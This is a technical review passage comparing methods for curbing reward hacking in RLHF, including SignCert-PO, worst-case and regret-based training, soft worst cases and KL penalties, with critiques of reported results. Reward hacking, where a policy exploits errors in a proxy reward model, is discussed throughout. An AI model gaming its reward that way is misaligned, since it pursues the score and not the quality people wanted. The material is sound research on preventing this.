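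One result changed between versions without explanation, which is a reason for caution about all these figures. Separate penalties beat PPO on TL;DR by 70.3% to 26.7% in the preprint, but by 50% to 30% in the published paper. The preprint's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Separate penalties beat PPO by 43.6 points and lost to AdvPO without references by 7, yet AdvPO without references beat PPO by only 6. A mismatch this large suggests that at least one of the results is unreliable, even though preferences among three policies needn't be consistent.

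### Advantage size and head geometry

Ono and colleagues' ablation of SignCert-PO is a rare controlled comparison of what to treat as uncertain. They kept everything else the same but treated the feature vectors as uncertain instead of the head, so responses with equal advantages get equal weights.

Under feature uncertainty, the worst case subtracts the same amount c from the size of every advantage:

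A_j − c · sign(A_j).

For example, with c = 0.8, advantages of 3, 1, −0.5 and −3.5 become 2.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −2.7. Only the response closest to the group average changes sign. Under head uncertainty, the amount subtracted is larger for responses with unusual features.

On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, the win rate was 21.0% for Dr.GRPO, 54.3% with feature uncertainty, and 60.0% with head uncertainty, which SignCert-PO uses. Feature uncertainty, where the weights depend only on the size of the advantage, therefore keeps about 85% of SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO. The other 5.7 points are about three times their standard error, but with only three random seeds per method, they are reasonable but not strong evidence that the head's geometry helps.

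The difference is small because most responses with low weights had scores close to their group's average and weren't outliers in feature space. Ono and colleagues sorted the responses from one training checkpoint into ten bins by weight. The average size of the advantage varied strongly between bins, but the average feature deviation varied little. This gives little support to their suggestion that reward hacking exploits responses with unusually large feature deviations, although the averages could hide a few such outliers.

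The size of the advantage may also account for much of the 0.72 rank correlation between the head radius and sign stability under whole-model noise. Ono and colleagues measured this correlation on eight responses to each of 500 prompts, counting how often each response's advantage kept its sign. A response that scores far above its group's average will usually keep a positive advantage whichever parameters change. Its head radius is also large, because the formula for the radius has the advantage in the numerator.

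Ono and colleagues don't report how well the size of the advantage alone predicts stability. Without that figure, the correlation doesn't show that the head radius captures uncertainty in the backbone. When they added noise to the input embeddings instead, the correlation was 0.67, which is what we would expect if the size of the advantage mattered under both kinds of noise. A stricter test would compare responses that have equal advantages but different head radii.

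### More accurate rewards and worse policies

SignCert-PO becomes more cautious as the quantile that sets ε increases. The table shows the effect on TL;DR when the reward model is trained on one labelled pair per prompt. Accuracy is how often the proxy and gold models agree about pairs of the policy's own responses, averaged over training.

| Quantile | Qwen2.5 1.5B accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B win rate | Pythia 1B accuracy | Pythia 1B win rate |
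|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr.GRPO) | 65.8% | 66.9% | 52.9% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 | 67.1% | 66.0% | 60.6% | 20.3% |
| 0.2 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 60.3% | 30.1% |
| 0.25 | 69.2% | 64.1% | 62.0% | 42.8% |
| 0.3 | 69.3% | 63.7% | 62.1% | 49.8% |
| 0.4 | 71.0% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.7% | 53.6% | 64.6% | 53.4% |

The clearest example of excessive caution in these experiments is Qwen, where each increase in the quantile made the proxy more accurate but the policy worse. With Pythia, where ordinary training ended in severe reward hacking, more caution helped up to a quantile of 0.4 and hurt at 0.5.

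Accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions because the proxy's accuracy is measured on responses the policy generates. A policy that stays close to its starting point produces familiar responses, which the proxy can rank fairly well, so the proxy could stay accurate indefinitely even if the policy never improved. Accuracy can also rise without raising the win rate, as it did by nearly 8 points in the Pythia run at a quantile of 0.1. High accuracy on the policy's responses is therefore a poor target for tuning the radius.

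The KL penalty probably explains much of the difference between the two models. Ono and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.1 for Qwen and 0.01 for Pythia, after searching for the best value. The penalty already gave the Qwen baseline strong protection, and SignCert-PO added a second form of caution.

A rough calculation shows how the quantile and the KL penalty combine. It assumes that advantages follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and it uses the version of SignCert-PO that subtracts the same amount c from the size of each advantage. The share of the original reward signal that remains is 1 − c·E|A|, where E|A| is about 0.80. At a quantile of 0.1, c is 0.13 and 90% remains. At 0.5, c is 0.67 and 46% remains. The weights don't reduce the KL penalty, so at a quantile of 0.5 a KL coefficient of 0.1 acts like one of about 0.22. Ono and colleagues had tried 0.2 for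 Dr.GRPO and found that 0.1 worked better. A lower KL coefficient might therefore recover some of the loss at high quantiles, but they report no joint search over the quantile and the coefficient for Qwen.

In the Pythia experiments, SignCert-PO beat Dr.GRPO at KL coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, but at 0.001 the gold score collapsed under both methods. SignCert-PO can therefore reduce the KL penalty a policy needs, but it couldn't replace the penalty in this test.

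The negative weights are another likely cause of the decline. At a quantile of 0.5, SignCert-PO reverses the advantages of half the responses. Reversing an advantage helps only if its sign was probably wrong. The Qwen proxy ranked about two-thirds of pairs correctly, so SignCert-PO probably reversed many correct signs. The Pythia proxy was close to guessing under ordinary training, so reversing its least certain signs would do less harm.

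The value of caution also changes with the amount of preference data. Ono and colleagues repeated the search with up to 20 labelled pairs per prompt, retuning the KL coefficient each time. The table gives the range of final win rates across the six SignCert-PO quantiles.

| Model and number of training pairs | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 116,000 | 21.0% | 20.3–60.0% |
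| Pythia 1B, 580,000 | 63.3% | 49.6–68.0% |
| Pythia 1B, 1.2 million | 55.3% | 66.8–77.9% |
| Pythia 1B, 2.3 million | 64.1% | 43.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 116,000 | 66.9% | 53.6–66.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 580,000 | 94.5% | 90.4–95.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 1.2 million | 94.3% | 90.4–95.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, 2.3 million | 95.3% | 94.3–96.9% |

When the reward model was trained on 2.3 million pairs, every SignCert-PO setting for Pythia did worse than Dr.GRPO, by between 8 and 21 points. The 0.4 quantile had the lowest win rate but the highest proxy accuracy, at 69.2%. This result is hard to reconcile with Ono and colleagues' conclusion that their method "does not hurt performance" when the reward model is already reliable. They describe reward models trained on more than a million pairs as overfitted, so this one may not count as reliable. But a robust method should be most useful when the reward model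 is unreliable. Under ordinary training, this proxy was also more accurate on the policy's responses than the three Pythia proxies trained on less data.

The Pythia result is still uncertain because each setting with more than 116,000 pairs had only one run. All six SignCert-PO runs are compared with the same Dr.GRPO baseline, so a baseline that scored high by chance could make them all look bad. It would have to be far above its typical score to explain the gap, however, because the six runs average about 15 points below it, while Dr.GRPO's standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points with the smallest dataset.

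For Qwen, five times as much preference data raised Dr.GRPO's win rate by nearly 28 points, far more than any choice of quantile did. Outside these experiments, developers would have to pay people for the extra labels. A more accurate reward model also reduced the benefit of caution for Pythia. Ono and colleagues tested a method that retrains the reward model after every 100,000 samples, reweighting its training data to match the policy's current responses. The method raised Dr.GRPO's win rate to 57.6% and SignCert-PO's to 62.3%, which cut SignCert-PO's lead from 39 points to less than 5.

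The range of radii that researchers try can also make a method look too cautious. In Ono and colleagues' tests on TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, AdvPO raised the score from 27.3% to 58.1%, while Dr.GRPO reached 66.9%, a pattern that fits excessive caution. However, the smallest value they tried for AdvPO's radius setting was 1, whereas SignCert-PO's lowest quantile left it close to ordinary training. With a radius near zero, AdvPO would also have been close to Dr.GRPO, so its lower score may reflect the search range more than the choice to treat the head as uncertain.

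### Conservative training before online adaptation

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism of caution in *Pessimism's Paradox*, arguing that it can cause reward hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy in two stages. They first used DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences about chatbot responses, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference model. They then trained each policy online against the average score of three reward models and measured its true performance by its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

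To measure reward hacking, they divide the proxy score and the true score each by its absolute value at the start of online training, then take the gap between the two. They add up this gap over the run, counting negative values as zero. The total was 31.1 for the lowest β, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They conclude that more conservative offline training leads to more reward hacking.

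Three values of β are too few to establish a trend. Sahoo and colleagues report the trend as statistically significant, but the damage scores would have a one-in-six chance of appearing in increasing order even if β had no effect. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of conservative offline training from that of a stronger online penalty.

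The damage measure has a more serious problem. The gap was negative for most of each run, meaning the true score had grown relative to the proxy score, the opposite of reward hacking. In the run with the lowest β, it fell to about −3 million. A ratio that large is possible only if one of the starting scores was almost exactly zero. The policy most likely got every problem wrong in its first evaluation. Sahoo and colleagues add a constant of about 0.00000012 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is 3 million. Any later correct answer would then make the gap hugely negative, and the measure would show no damage. The low-β policy may therefore have done well on this measure because it scored zero in its first evaluation.

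Sahoo and colleagues' measurements give little support to their explanation for the trend. They argue that a high β makes the policy's responses less varied, which moves them into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three policies had nearly identical entropy, a measure of how varied their output is, at 0.81 to 0.82. The high-β policy's entropy rose slightly during online training, and its responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's were. The reward models did disagree more about the high-β policy's responses, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with 1.80.

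Entropy also rises with β in theory. Sahoo and colleagues prove this in their appendix, although they state the opposite elsewhere. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. The best policy under a KL penalty then gives the better response a probability of 96% when β is 0.31 and 60% when β is 2.38, so the more conservative policy, with the higher β, is more varied.

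Even a convincing version of this experiment would provide little evidence about uncertainty sets. DPO's β limits how far the policy moves from a reference model and doesn't specify which reward models are plausible. The online stage then maximises the ensemble's average score rather than its worst-case score. Limiting movement from a reference model and training against a worst case both discourage unfamiliar responses, so a policy trained with either might enter a later, less protected stage with little training on them. Researchers could test this concern for uncertainty sets by training one policy against a worst case and another against the fitted reward, then continuing to train both against the same unprotected reward model.

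## Reducing caution without narrowing the set

Developers who find worst-case training too cautious can keep the same uncertainty set but change how the worst case enters the objective. They can also relax the KL penalty, which adds its own caution, although researchers disagree about when that is safe.

### Mixing the fitted and worst-case rewards

The simplest change is to average the two objectives. Yan and colleagues train the policy on

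J_λ = λ J_fitted + (1 − λ) J_worst,

where J_fitted is the usual objective under a nominal reward model and J_worst is the lowest value of the same objective over the uncertainty set. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary RLHF, and λ = 0 gives pure worst-case training. Both terms contain the full KL penalty, so λ doesn't change it. Yan and colleagues argue that pure worst-case training often gives mediocre results everywhere and relies on a precisely modelled set, which is hard to build for a language model.

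For a ball of radius ε around a fitted head ŵ, the mixture is

λ g·ŵ + (1 − λ)(g·ŵ − ε‖g‖) = g·ŵ − (1 − λ)ε‖g‖.

This mixture is the worst case over a smaller ball, of radius (1 − λ)ε. In the first section's example, answer D had a fitted score of 1.2, and a radius of 1.5 lowered its worst-case score to −0.3. With λ = 0.6, the mixture scores D at 0.6, as a radius of 0.6 would, and the policy produces D 65% of the time instead of 43%. Mixing shrinks other sets too, because it pulls every reward model in the set towards the fitted one. For a ball, mixing therefore has the same effect as reducing ε, and the worst-case guarantee covers only the smaller set. Mixing is more useful for an ensemble, whose radius developers can't choose directly.

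Yan and colleagues tested the mixture with their five-head reward model, raising λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. After 200 training steps, average benchmark accuracy with λ = 0.4 was 0.99% higher than under ordinary RLHF, and with λ = 0.6 it was 1.40% higher. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%, respectively. The more cautious setting, λ = 0.4, had the smaller gain early and the larger gain later, as we would expect if reward hacking builds up during training, but the differences between the two settings are small.

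The early results also suggest that the pure worst case (λ = 0) was too cautious. At 200 steps, λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6 did better than λ = 0 on most benchmarks, with exceptions such as LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. But the benchmarks test skills, so they don't measure how much human-preferred quality each policy lost.

### A soft worst case

A different approach lets the adversary consider any plausible score but charges it for choosing unlikely ones. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each response's single score with a probability distribution p over possible scores. The distribution could come from an ensemble or from a Gaussian posterior over the head, so the method works with any scope. For each response, the adversary picks a new distribution Q and pays β times its KL divergence from p:

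r_soft = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define

Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z,

which shifts probability towards low scores. Taking logarithms gives r = −β log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the objective into

β KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

r_soft = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

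If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the adversary moves the mean down by σ²/β and pays a charge of σ²/(2β), half as much. The soft worst case is therefore

μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty that Coste and colleagues applied to ensembles, with its coefficient now tied to β.

The general formula approaches the mean when β is very large, because exp(−r/β) is then close to 1 − r/β. For an ensemble of m equally weighted members, the result always lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β log m, so it approaches the lowest score as β goes to zero.

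Responses A and C from the earlier ensemble example show what happens in between. The five members scored A at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and C at 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6.

| β | A, exact | A, Gaussian formula | C, exact | C, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 | 1.02 | −18 |

At β = 1, the exact formula ranks C above A, but the Gaussian formula reverses this order. It penalises C for its one unusually high score, although no member scored C below 1. At β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula values both responses far below their lowest scores. Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an ensemble of ten and point out that no distribution over the members' scores could justify such a low value.

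They nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula as the default for small ensembles. With few members, the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and the data provide little information about the distribution's finer shape. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. The two formulas agree for a Gaussian posterior over a linear head.

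Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the policy's KL coefficient as the adversary's penalty coefficient, β, so that there is one fewer setting to tune. But this makes the adversary stronger whenever developers relax the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the variance coefficient 1/(2β) is 50, so a standard deviation of only 0.3 lowers a response's score by 4.5 points. Coste and colleagues used a variance coefficient of 0.5 in their best-of-n experiments. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the KL and adversary coefficients have different roles and needn't be equal. Their paper includes no training runs, so it doesn't show whether using one value for both works.

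The posterior alone doesn't require caution either. The paper starts from a Bayesian model of the same problem and derives the formula with the opposite sign, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The minus sign is therefore a choice, made to guard against reward hacking.

### Worst-case regret

Worst-case value penalises a policy for a low score even if every other policy would have scored just as badly. Regret removes this part of the penalty by comparing the policy with the best alternative under the same reward model. For one prompt with scores s_i and policy probabilities π_i, it is

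regret = max_i s_i − Σ_i π_i s_i.

Regret stays the same if every score falls by 100. AdvPO's reference responses also cancel such shifts, but they stay fixed, whereas regret is measured against the best alternative, which changes with the reward model.

Wang and colleagues train the policy to minimise its worst-case regret. For each prompt, their uncertainty set contains every list of response scores whose total absolute difference from the fitted scores r̂_i is at most δ, a limit known as an l1 budget. The scores share no parameters, so the adversary can raise one response's score without changing that of a nearly identical one.

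The worst case has a simple form. If the adversary raises the score of response i by δ and makes it the best response, the best score rises by δ relative to its fitted value, but the policy's expected score rises by only π_i δ. The adversary gains (1 − π_i)δ. Lowering the score of another response j would gain only π_j δ, which can't be more because the probabilities sum to one. The adversary therefore spends its whole budget on the response with the largest r̂_i − δπ_i, one with a high fitted score that the policy rarely produces. The worst-case regret is

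δ + max_i (r̂_i − δπ_i) − Σ_i π_i r̂_i.

If the adversary instead minimises the policy's value, it lowers the score of the response that the policy produces most often. The worst-case value is

Σ_i π_i r̂_i − δ max_i π_i.

Suppose three responses have fitted scores of 3, 2 and 1, and δ = 4. The table compares the best policy under each criterion. The last column assumes that the first response's true score is 0 and that the other two fitted scores are correct, an error within the budget.

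| Policy chosen by | Probabilities | Value if the fitted scores are right | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Value if the first response is overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted reward | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Worst-case value | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.58, 0.33, 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 2.17 | 0.75 |

The value-based policy gives all three responses equal probability regardless of their ranking, because the adversary would attack any response the policy favoured. The regret-based policy gives higher-ranked responses more probability. Its probabilities make r̂_i − 4π_i equal to 0.67 for all three responses, so no response is a better target for the adversary than the others.

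Wang and colleagues prove that the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the value-based one whenever the fitted scores rank the responses correctly. The theorem doesn't cover the last column, where the ranking is wrong and the value-based policy does better. Reward hacking exploits such ranking errors, so the case for the regret-based policy depends on how often the reward model makes them.

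The set also doesn't distinguish normal responses from nonsense. As δ grows, the regret-based policy approaches equal probability for every possible response. Most possible token sequences for a real prompt are nonsense, so a policy near this limit would mostly produce nonsense, even though equal probabilities look like sensible hedging in a three-response example.

### The regret benchmark

In practice, Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt. They replace the maximum with a smooth approximation and turn the adversary's choice into a bonus added to the fitted score. Responses with high scores and low probabilities receive the largest bonuses. In the version that performed best, the budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the initial model.

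The policy had 0.5 billion parameters and trained on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The proxy reward model had about 184 million parameters and agreed with a larger gold reward model on 85.7% of held-out pairs. Each method ran for 300 updates with five random seeds and no KL penalty. The table shows each method's largest improvement in gold score over the initial policy. GRPO is the algorithm that Dr.GRPO derives from.

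| Method | What may vary | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | Scores | 1.43 |
| GRPO | Nothing | 1.27 |
| PPO | Nothing | 1.20 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | Scores | 1.17 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | Choice among five models | 1.00 |
| Ensemble mean | Choice among five models | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | Scores | 0.79 |

These results don't show which parameters to treat as uncertain. The regret and value methods both use sets over scores, so scope can't explain the gap between 1.43 and 0.79. The ensemble members were built on different, smaller networks than the main proxy, so their lower results may reflect weaker reward models. The benchmark includes no set over a head or a whole network, though developers could define regret for those too. With a linear head in a ball of radius ε, the worst-case gap between a policy and an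 alternative is the fitted gap plus ε times the distance between their average features.

Even the effect of regret is hard to isolate. The simpler regret method beat worst-case value by 0.38 but fell short of both GRPO and PPO, so the method's lead over ordinary training depended on the smooth bonus and growing budget. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for the version with those features and used the stronger reward model to tune it. They describe no similar search for the worst-case value method, which received the same budget information. A budget that suits regret can be too large for worst-case value, as the three-response example shows.

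Another doubt is that the formula for the smooth bonus depends on the sampled responses having similar probabilities. If all 16 responses have equal scores and probabilities, a budget of 40 gives each a bonus of 2.5. If one response is a million times less likely than the rest, every bonus falls below 0.0001, and even with ten times the budget they would all stay below 0.001. Such ratios are common in language models, because ten extra tokens, each with a probability of one in four, make a response about a million times less likely. As written, the method would then be almost identical to GRPO. Unless the code handles response length differently, something other than the regret bonus may explain the improvement from 1.27 to 1.43.

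The advantage also depended on the proxy's quality. The methods performed similarly with a proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. With one that agreed on only 73.6%, reward hacking was more severe and the methods differed more.

### Radii based on comparison counts

Caution can also vary with the amount of data behind each score. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response a its own interval, r̂_a ± κ_a. The worst case lowers each score by κ_a, and the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

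π_robust(a) ∝ π_DPO(a) exp(−κ_a/β).

Developers can therefore train a policy with DPO in the usual way and reweight its responses afterwards.

The radius κ_a comes from a graph that links responses people have compared. Each diagonal entry of the graph's Laplacian matrix L is the number of comparisons involving that response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between that pair. The radius is proportional to the square root of the response's diagonal entry in the pseudoinverse of L. Suppose people compared A with B 100 times and B with C once. With a proportionality constant of 1, the radii are 0.34 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.67 for C. The adjustment divides C's probability relative to A by about 26 at β = 0.1, but lowers it by only 28% at β = 1.

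In a small simulated gridworld with safe and risky actions, this method earned 6.9% more than ordinary DPO and broke constraints 73% less often. The graph suits problems where the same few actions recur in many comparisons, but most responses in a language model's training data appear only once or twice. For their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a different score, based on how clearly the DPO model preferred one response to the other. Preference accuracy stayed at 58% after reweighting, so the test provides little evidence for the comparison-based set in language models.

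### The KL penalty as a second source of caution

In Ahmed and colleagues' formula, the radii can change which response has the higher score, while β, the weight on the KL penalty, controls how strongly the policy acts on the difference. Suppose two responses have fitted scores of 2 and 1, radii of 1.5 and 0.2, and equal probabilities under the reference model. Their worst-case scores are 0.5 and 0.8, so the robust policy produces the first response 43% of the time at β = 1 and 5% at β = 0.1. Weakening the KL penalty therefore makes the policy rely more on the worst-case scores, which helps if they rank the responses correctly and does more damage if they don't.

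Xu and colleagues argue that PET doesn't need a KL penalty, because training the reward model against the policy already provides enough pessimism and the penalty only loosens the theoretical bound on the policy's shortfall. A looser bound doesn't mean that the policy is worse, but PET's win rate was higher without the penalty. They report only one penalty coefficient, 0.05, so a weaker penalty might have done better than none.

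Wang and colleagues also reject the KL penalty, arguing that keeping a policy close to its starting point doesn't correct the reward model's errors. They note that developers have trained large reasoning models without one. But at least one of their examples used rule-based rewards, which are harder to exploit than a learned score.

Ono and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about SignCert-PO, which did well with a KL coefficient of 0.01 but collapsed at 0.001. Both groups trained Pythia models with one billion parameters on TL;DR, so the base model and task don't explain the disagreement.

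A more likely explanation is that PET changes the reward model itself. Its corrections remain in place throughout policy training, whereas SignCert-PO only reweights each batch of responses. If the reward model overrates a flaw equally in all eight responses to a prompt, the error cancels out of their advantages, and reweighting can't discourage the flaw. PET can lower the scores of responses with the flaw relative to reference responses without it. PET's wider scope, presumably the whole reward model, may also help.

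SignCert-PO's way of setting ε may matter just as much. Because ε is a quantile of each batch's radii, the weights stay the same if the policy drifts into unfamiliar text and every radius halves. The method therefore doesn't slow the policy as its responses become less reliable overall. A KL penalty does slow it, because the penalty grows with distance from the reference model.

Differences in the training setup may also contribute. The KL coefficients, 0.05 in one study and 0.01 in the other, aren't directly comparable because the reward models learned from different labels and may score on different scales. If every score doubled, the coefficient would also have to double to keep the same balance. But reward scale can't explain why PET worked without a penalty. Xu and colleagues' training run was long enough for reward hacking, since the policy trained on the original reward model collapsed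 in the same setup without a penalty. A longer run might still have exposed errors that PET had missed.

Wang and colleagues' regret method is an intermediate case. They removed the KL penalty from every method in their benchmark and observe that all the methods can deteriorate once the policy moves too far from the initial model. Their best version still uses KL divergence to set the adversary's budget, so in principle it becomes more cautious as the policy moves away, even though the policy isn't directly penalized for moving.
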